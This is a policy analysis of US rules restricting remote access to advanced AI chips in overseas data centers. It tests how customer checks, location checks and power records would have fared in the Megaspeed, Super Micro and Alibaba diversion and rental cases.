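Under the remote-access rule, a company selling servers to Larkspur is expected to obtain information about Larkspur's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of Larkspur's customers, directly or indirectly.

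This question covers more than where a company is headquartered. A customer might be based in Singapore and have a Singaporean parent, but be controlled by an investor in China. BIS wants such links in the records so that companies can't escape the rule by reorganizing or creating a separate business. Holland & Knight reads this as an expansive view of the "ultimate parent" that considers control as well as ownership.

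If Larkspur can't or won't provide the information, the seller must treat this as a red flag. BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This gives Larkspur a strong incentive to keep good records, because sellers may otherwise decide not to sell to Larkspur.

A seller that ships chips without a license must also warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's approval, so Larkspur couldn't easily claim that it hadn't known about the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the company using or transferring the chips for a restricted use would have to obtain the license.

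| Record | Who prepares it | When BIS receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on a data center's customers and their owners | The data center, which gives information to the seller | When it asks |
| Warning about later changes of use | The seller | When it asks |
| Report on a recommender system | The supplier | When the supplier claims the exemption |
| Report on chips for a US company in one of the five countries | The exporter | Every month |
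| License application | The seller or data center | Before the restricted activity |

The first record in the table is the most useful for finding the real user, but private companies mostly keep it to themselves. The government does not routinely receive a list of the companies that rent chips abroad, so if BIS suspected that Dunmore was working for a Chinese developer, it would have to know which seller or data center to ask.

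### What the checks can miss

The presumption of knowledge applies when a data center refuses to answer, but not when it lies convincingly. Larkspur could give the seller a complete set of ownership papers for Dunmore without mentioning the Chinese company that was paying for the work. The seller would have little reason to investigate further, because it wants to make the sale.

The rule also puts most pressure on data centers that are still buying chips, because the seller's knowledge matters at the time of the transaction. If Larkspur has all the chips it needs, no seller will ask for its latest customer records, and Larkspur itself is mainly responsible for noticing a new Chinese customer. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence wouldn't reveal the new customer either.

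Contracts can fill part of this gap. Katten recommends that operators ban resale and restricted use, keep the right to audit and suspend customers, and ask customers to state whether they plan to train models. It also advises lenders to check these matters before financing a data center. These measures would help an honest operator find customers who break the rules, but they don't provide a check on the operator.

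### Can BIS control a service?

BIS's authority is clearest when someone ships a chip. If a server maker sells 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian data center and knows that a Chinese company will use them, BIS can license the export. BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of its existing limits on chips for Chinese companies.

The rule's legal basis is weaker when the chips are already abroad and only the customer changes. BIS calls this a transfer of the chips, although they stay in the same racks under the same owner. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority from the chips to a service that foreign companies provide. It adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

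BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens its legal position. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it hasn't become law. Congress described the bill as expanding the government's powers to control remote access through the cloud. A data center challenging the rule could ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. BIS could answer that an agency may ask for clearer wording without admitting that its existing powers are insufficient. Enacting the bill would largely settle this argument for future rentals.

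### Were the rentals already illegal?

BIS's position on past rentals has caused a separate dispute. BIS says that the 2023 control was never limited to chips that Chinese companies received themselves, and that companies that violated it should voluntarily report themselves. National Law Review ridicules this as the discovery of a ban that had supposedly existed all along unnoticed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

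The claim is narrower than a ban on all rentals to China. Under BIS's reading, a data center that rented 10% of its chips to a Chinese company would not have broken the 2023 rule unless that company had also been behind the purchase. But many operators could have designed a whole data center for one Chinese customer believing this was lawful, and BIS's earlier advice that its regulations did not cover computing services would help their defense.

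BIS's more recent guidance could support either side. On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license for chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It also told bona fide data center operators who were otherwise following the regulations that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* notes that these operators could also keep storing and servicing the chips. An operator could reasonably have taken the guidance as permission to continue as before, although BIS didn't say that a Chinese company could use more than half of the capacity.

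A company that reports itself might receive more lenient treatment, but it would also give BIS evidence of conduct that a court might not consider a violation. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

### The cost of compliance and enforcement

Holland & Knight expects the rule to place a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, cloud providers and data centers. Much of the work is tracing customers' ownership, because a data center must know which customers are restricted before it can calculate how much computing power it provides to them. An operator with fewer than 758 H100s and no linked sites has less to do because it can't exceed the new limit, but it still has to check whether a Chinese customer uses more than half of its capacity.

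Some data centers may decide it's simpler to turn away all Chinese customers. BIS would then have fewer licenses to review, but the data centers would lose lawful business, and customers might move to providers that ask fewer questions.

BIS has taken on a lot of monitoring. Besides reviewing licenses, it will receive monthly shipment reports and recommender filings, and it plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. Unread reports wouldn't deter anyone, so investigators would also need time to compare the paperwork with what is happening at particular data centers.

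The government's internal divisions could make this harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement's unusual wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule, which BIS must now interpret and enforce.

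### Renting in Virginia, buying in China

The remote-access limit doesn't apply to data centers in the United States. According to National Law Review, chips installed there haven't been exported, and the regulations define a transfer as a change within a foreign country. A Chinese company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could therefore rent the same number in Virginia without one under this rule. The Commerce Department proposed customer checks in 2024 that would have covered foreign customers of American data centers, but they never took effect.

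Chips in the United States are less of a concern because American officials can inspect a data center and demand its operator's records more easily than they could abroad. But they still have to know which customer to look for, and a model trained in Virginia is just as useful to its owner as one trained in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap because it addresses who uses a chip remotely, regardless of whether the chip has left the country.

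A BIS rule from January (Federal Register, 2026) had already made it easier to export some chips to China itself. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these limits, but the B200 is too powerful. BIS used to presume it would refuse applications to export such chips from the United States to China or Macau. It now considers them case by case if the applicant meets certain conditions. It still presumes it will refuse applications to send the chips to a Chinese company's data center in another country.

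Together, the two rules produce different results for a Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H200s. The third row assumes that the company uses less than half of the data center.

| Arrangement | US licensing policy |
|---|---|
| Buy them from the United States for use in China | Case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
| Buy them for its own data center in Malaysia | Presumption of refusal |
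| Rent them from a Malaysian data center | Case-by-case review |
| Rent them from an American data center | No license under the remote-access rule |

The risk that the company will train a dangerous model doesn't easily explain this order, because the chips can do the same work in all four cases. The policy makes more sense as a response to diversion, since BIS can more easily track a licensed sale or a chip in the United States than a chip that a Chinese company owns in a third country. But chips in China are the hardest for the United States to inspect after delivery.

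### Malaysia's own disclosure plan

Malaysia may soon collect some of the information BIS lacks. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

Officials could check the number of chips against the data center's power use. If a data center imports 10,000 chips that need 2.2 kW each, it should draw about 22 MW when they are all working hard. If it never draws more than 5 MW, officials would have good reason to ask where the rest of the chips are. Some might be in storage or waiting for installation, so the mismatch wouldn't prove diversion. The operator would find it difficult to hide the mismatch by exaggerating its power use, because the local electricity company would have its own record of the power supplied.

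Malaysia's import figures would also be useful to BIS if the two governments agreed to share their records. If American exporters reported sending 10,000 chips to a company and the company declared only 8,000 imports, the governments could investigate the difference. BIS would still need the data center's customer records to find out whether a Chinese company was over the limit.

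## What would the data have shown in known diversion and rental cases?

Location checks would probably have exposed the smuggling alleged in the Super Micro case months before a US inspection did. They would not have flagged the Chinese company Alibaba's rental of chips in Southeast Asia, because those chips didn't have to move. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could have identified Alibaba before it used any chips, but would have worked poorly against a buyer that, according to prosecutors, forged its paperwork. Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, is harder to classify because investigators haven't established whether its chips stayed in place. Public lists of cloud regions would not have revealed a problem in any of these cases.

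### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became an official NVIDIA cloud partner that year, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that looks for illicit trade in public records, links the company to $4.6 billion of NVIDIA imports from 2022 to 2025. Citing Bloomberg and the New York Times, it says Megaspeed was the largest importer in Southeast Asia. Crypto News Navigator attributes the same total to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records covering 136,000 GPUs. That is about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for an advanced AI chip and its share of a server.

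The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes what followed, based on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025, investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The statement, dated November 16, 2026, announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

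| Claim about Megaspeed | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| It imported about $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware | Reported from customs records |
| It sent chips to China | Suspected, with no charges; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary re-exported chips | Under investigation in Malaysia |
| It has Chinese owners | C4ADS sees possible ties; NVIDIA says it has no Chinese shareholders |
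| It rented chips to Alibaba | Reported by the press; NVIDIA says the services were permitted |

### Were Megaspeed's chips still in place?

Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, re-exported any of the servers it imported for local data centers. After months, the ministry still had no answer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. On November 12, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs, but it did not disclose how many it had.

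NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Megaspeed, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to Tom's Hardware. But a count of deployed GPUs would not include any that Megaspeed bought and never installed. To rule out diversion, NVIDIA would have to compare the serial numbers it found with those it had sold, including sales through resellers. It would also have to give the date of the count, because a company can move its chips afterward.

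Power records suggest how many GPUs a site could have run. An H100 can draw 0.7 kW, and doubling this to allow for the rest of the server gives 1.4 kW. The GPUs at Colossus 2 need about 2.2 kW each. At these rates, 136,000 GPUs would need between 190 and 300 MW. A site in Malaysia had set aside 68.4 MW for Megaspeed, one of its tenants, which is enough for about 31,000 to 49,000 GPUs. The rest would have had to be at other sites or in storage.

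This doesn't show that any GPUs were missing, since Megaspeed also used other sites. But Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg found a similar mismatch between the data center capacity Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported. An official with a list of Megaspeed's buildings and their power contracts could have asked about the mismatch as the imports arrived.

Regular location checks would have gone further. If each GPU had been required to send a signed reply to a nearby landmark server within 60 days of import, officials could have compared the replies with customs records and NVIDIA's serial numbers. They would then have had either good evidence that the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia or a list of overdue chips to look for. No such requirement existed when Megaspeed was buying chips, and NVIDIA did not introduce its own monitoring software until December 2025.

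Megaspeed's loss of its Malaysian site shows why the checks would have to continue. Yahoo Finance's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the landlord, Bridge Data Centers, ended Megaspeed's contract and gave the 68.4 MW to another cloud provider, Zenplayer. Bridge told its lenders about this in February 2026, although Tom's Hardware dates the termination to April. Any GPUs Megaspeed had installed there would have had to move. They might have gone to another Malaysian building, but a count before the move would not show where they went.

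### Who was behind Megaspeed?

KYC checks could have given NVIDIA reasons for caution as early as 2023, when the customer had just split from a Chinese gaming business. Reporters who later visited found little sign of a company spending billions of dollars. Only two employees were at the Singapore office on one weekday, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, and IBTimes Australia mentions another office in a shopping mall. These findings justify an investigation but don't prove smuggling, because a cloud company can run large data centers with a small head office.

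Ownership records have not settled the matter. An NVIDIA spokesperson reportedly said that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China. Both could be right if the direct shareholders are outside China but an ultimate owner has ties to China. Checking only the shareholder register would miss that owner.

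A sales ban also works only if it covers the right companies. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after NVIDIA put it on the "no sell" list. He also asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The government statement doesn't address either point. Megaspeed wholly owns Speedmatrix, so a basic ownership check should connect the two.

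Public region lists would have added little. Neither the Oxford censuses nor the OECD's automated measure covers Megaspeed. Even if they had covered it, an H100 for rent in Malaysia would have looked like a lawful import.

### The Super Micro indictment

The alleged diversion is much clearer in the case US prosecutors announced in March 2026. They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw (a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro), Ruei-Tsang Chang (who worked in its Taiwan office) and Ting-Wei Sun (an outside broker). *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that the case concerns people associated with the company and states that the company is not a defendant.

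The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route:

1. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro, often after assembling the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan.
3. The servers went on to Company-1 in Southeast Asia.
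4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and they continued to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They don't give a total for all the servers diverted, so the $2.5 billion may include servers that weren't diverted.

The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, adds that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers it was buying. To satisfy auditors, the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of replica servers. Sun and another broker used a hair dryer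 to move serial number stickers between boxes and replicas before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

Part of this account is no longer only an accusation, because Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

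### When would someone have noticed?

A replica has no working GPU to sign a message, so it would have been difficult to pass location checks with stickers. With the same 60-day deadline, the servers diverted in April and May 2025 would all have been overdue by mid-July, before Super Micro's audit in August and about five months before the Commerce Department's inspection. Checks on the first purchases could have revealed a problem in 2024.

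Company-1 could have explained the silence by saying the servers were still in storage, a convenient excuse because the replicas were in warehouses. Officials would therefore need either a limit on how long a buyer may keep chips offline or the right to choose some boxes and have staff switch on the contents. An inspector who ran such a check in December 2025 would have found the replicas within minutes.

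There was a simpler way to check the false leases. At $34,000 per GPU, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 GPUs, which would need between 100 and 160 MW. The data center's landlord could have said whether Company-1 really rented that much space, and the electricity company could have said whether anyone was using the power. Neither would have needed to reveal anything about what the chips were computing.

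Super Micro's KYC checks produced warnings, and compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. More forms from the buyer would not have helped, because Company-1's executives were allegedly helping to write false ones, so compliance staff needed evidence from someone with nothing to gain from the sale.

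A search of public cloud listings would not have found the servers either. Chinese buyers had no reason to advertise smuggled GPUs, and Company-1 could have bought servers without offering any for rent.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Experts cited by The New York Times in October 2025 estimated that smugglers had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of restricted chips into China. Known cases can help test this rough estimate. The chip counts below assume Megaspeed's average of $34,000 per GPU, except for the 56 chips that C4ADS counted directly.

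| Evidence | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro case, April–May 2025 | At least $510 million | 15,000 |
| Super Micro case, all purchases by Company-1 | $2.5 billion | 74,000 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, a US smuggling case | At least $160 million | 4,700 |
| 50 shipments found by C4ADS, 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | 400 |
| Purchases by Chinese universities found by C4ADS | $1.7 million | 56 |

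The cases add up to about 20,000 chips if only the April–May servers in the Super Micro case reached China, and about 79,000 if all of Company-1's purchases did. The main assumption is the price per chip. The universities paid about $30,000 per chip, which is close to the Megaspeed figure, but C4ADS's 50 shipments included some older and cheaper models. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the Super Micro case, which is hard to reconcile with the $510 million figure. That sum would buy fewer than 1,000 servers only if each cost more than half a million dollars.

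These cases rest on different kinds of evidence. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Others in the network allegedly relabeled the chips with an invented brand. C4ADS instead searched trade data for shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutes. It counted only chips named in the documents and covered only six months of the Chinese records, so it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

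Press investigations suggest a higher figure. Transformer cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips secretly reached China in three months. At $34,000 each, that is about 29,000 chips, or 118,000 a year if the trade continued at that pace. The total would then reach 200,000, the low end of "hundreds of thousands", in less than two years. The number of chips would be lower if the $1 billion reflected black-market prices, and some of them may also be counted in the Super Micro total.

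The evidence therefore supports a range of about 20,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The low end is the sum of known cases, including unproven allegations, and the high end is expert judgment with some support from the Financial Times figure. Even 200,000 chips would only match Colossus, the largest known AI cluster in March 2025.

Two unresolved investigations could raise the low end. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs turned out to be in China, the low end would rise by 68,000. Singapore prosecutors have charged a Chinese executive over his companies' purchases of 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 GPUs at eight per server. They allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by the seller, but this does not establish where the servers went.

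### Alibaba's rented chips

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips into China if it can use them remotely in another country. Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed rented NVIDIA capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba at many sites in Southeast Asia. According to IBTimes Australia, The New York Times reported that almost $2 billion of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. NVIDIA's spokesperson reportedly said that Megaspeed's services were permitted.

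These accounts come from journalists, and no court or agency has confirmed them. They also do not show how many of the chips Alibaba used or what it did with them. In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to the Commerce Department citing press reports that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had trained AI models on NVIDIA chips abroad. Her letter, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, is not independent evidence because it relies on those reports.

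Every chip in such a rental could pass a location check. A GPU in Johor would reply to a landmark in Singapore just as quickly whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou.

Megaspeed's own files would have been much more useful. A KYC check would have identified Alibaba as a Chinese company before the rental began, and the bills would have shown how many GPUs it used and for how long. The landlord's records would not have been enough, because a landlord does not necessarily know who its tenant's customers are.

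For the information to matter, a rule would also have had to restrict such rentals. Until November 2026, cloud companies widely believed that they were legal, so Megaspeed could have recorded Alibaba's name and continued renting to it. BIS now requires a license for rentals above the equivalent of 757 H100s. At $34,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 59,000 GPUs, so Alibaba would have exceeded the limit by using just over 1% of them.

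The difference matters for training. If all 59,000 chips were H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which exceeds the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The chips were in two countries and may have served many customers, so this is an upper limit on a single training run, not an estimate of what Alibaba trained.

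Suppliers have also started to ask about cloud providers' customers. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has instructed providers to sell no more than 49% of their computing services to customers in China. This would help a provider stay below BIS's older limit of half a data center, but not the new limit. A provider with 4,000 H100s could follow NVIDIA's instruction and still rent 1,960 to Chinese companies, more than twice what BIS now allows without a license.

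If it had instead rented through a shell company, detecting Alibaba's involvement would have depended on accurate ownership records, which Megaspeed would have had little reason to question.

### Comparing the cases

One company can offer both diversion and rental, so a clean result from a check for one does not rule out the other. Ja Ian Chong, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore quoted by IBTimes Australia, says that Chinese firms can use data centers in Singapore and Malaysia without importing the chips, and that the ease of shipping through both countries also attracts smugglers. The table assumes that each check had been in place from the start.

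| Case | Public region lists | Location checks | KYC checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, suspected diversion | No warning | A list of any silent GPUs about 60 days after import | Reasons for caution from 2023, but uncertain ownership |
| Super Micro, alleged diversion | No warning | Servers from April–May 2025 overdue by mid-July | Doubts among compliance staff, but false records and alleged interference |
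| Alibaba, reported rental | No warning | No warning, because the chips could stay in place | Alibaba's name before the rental began, if the records were honest |
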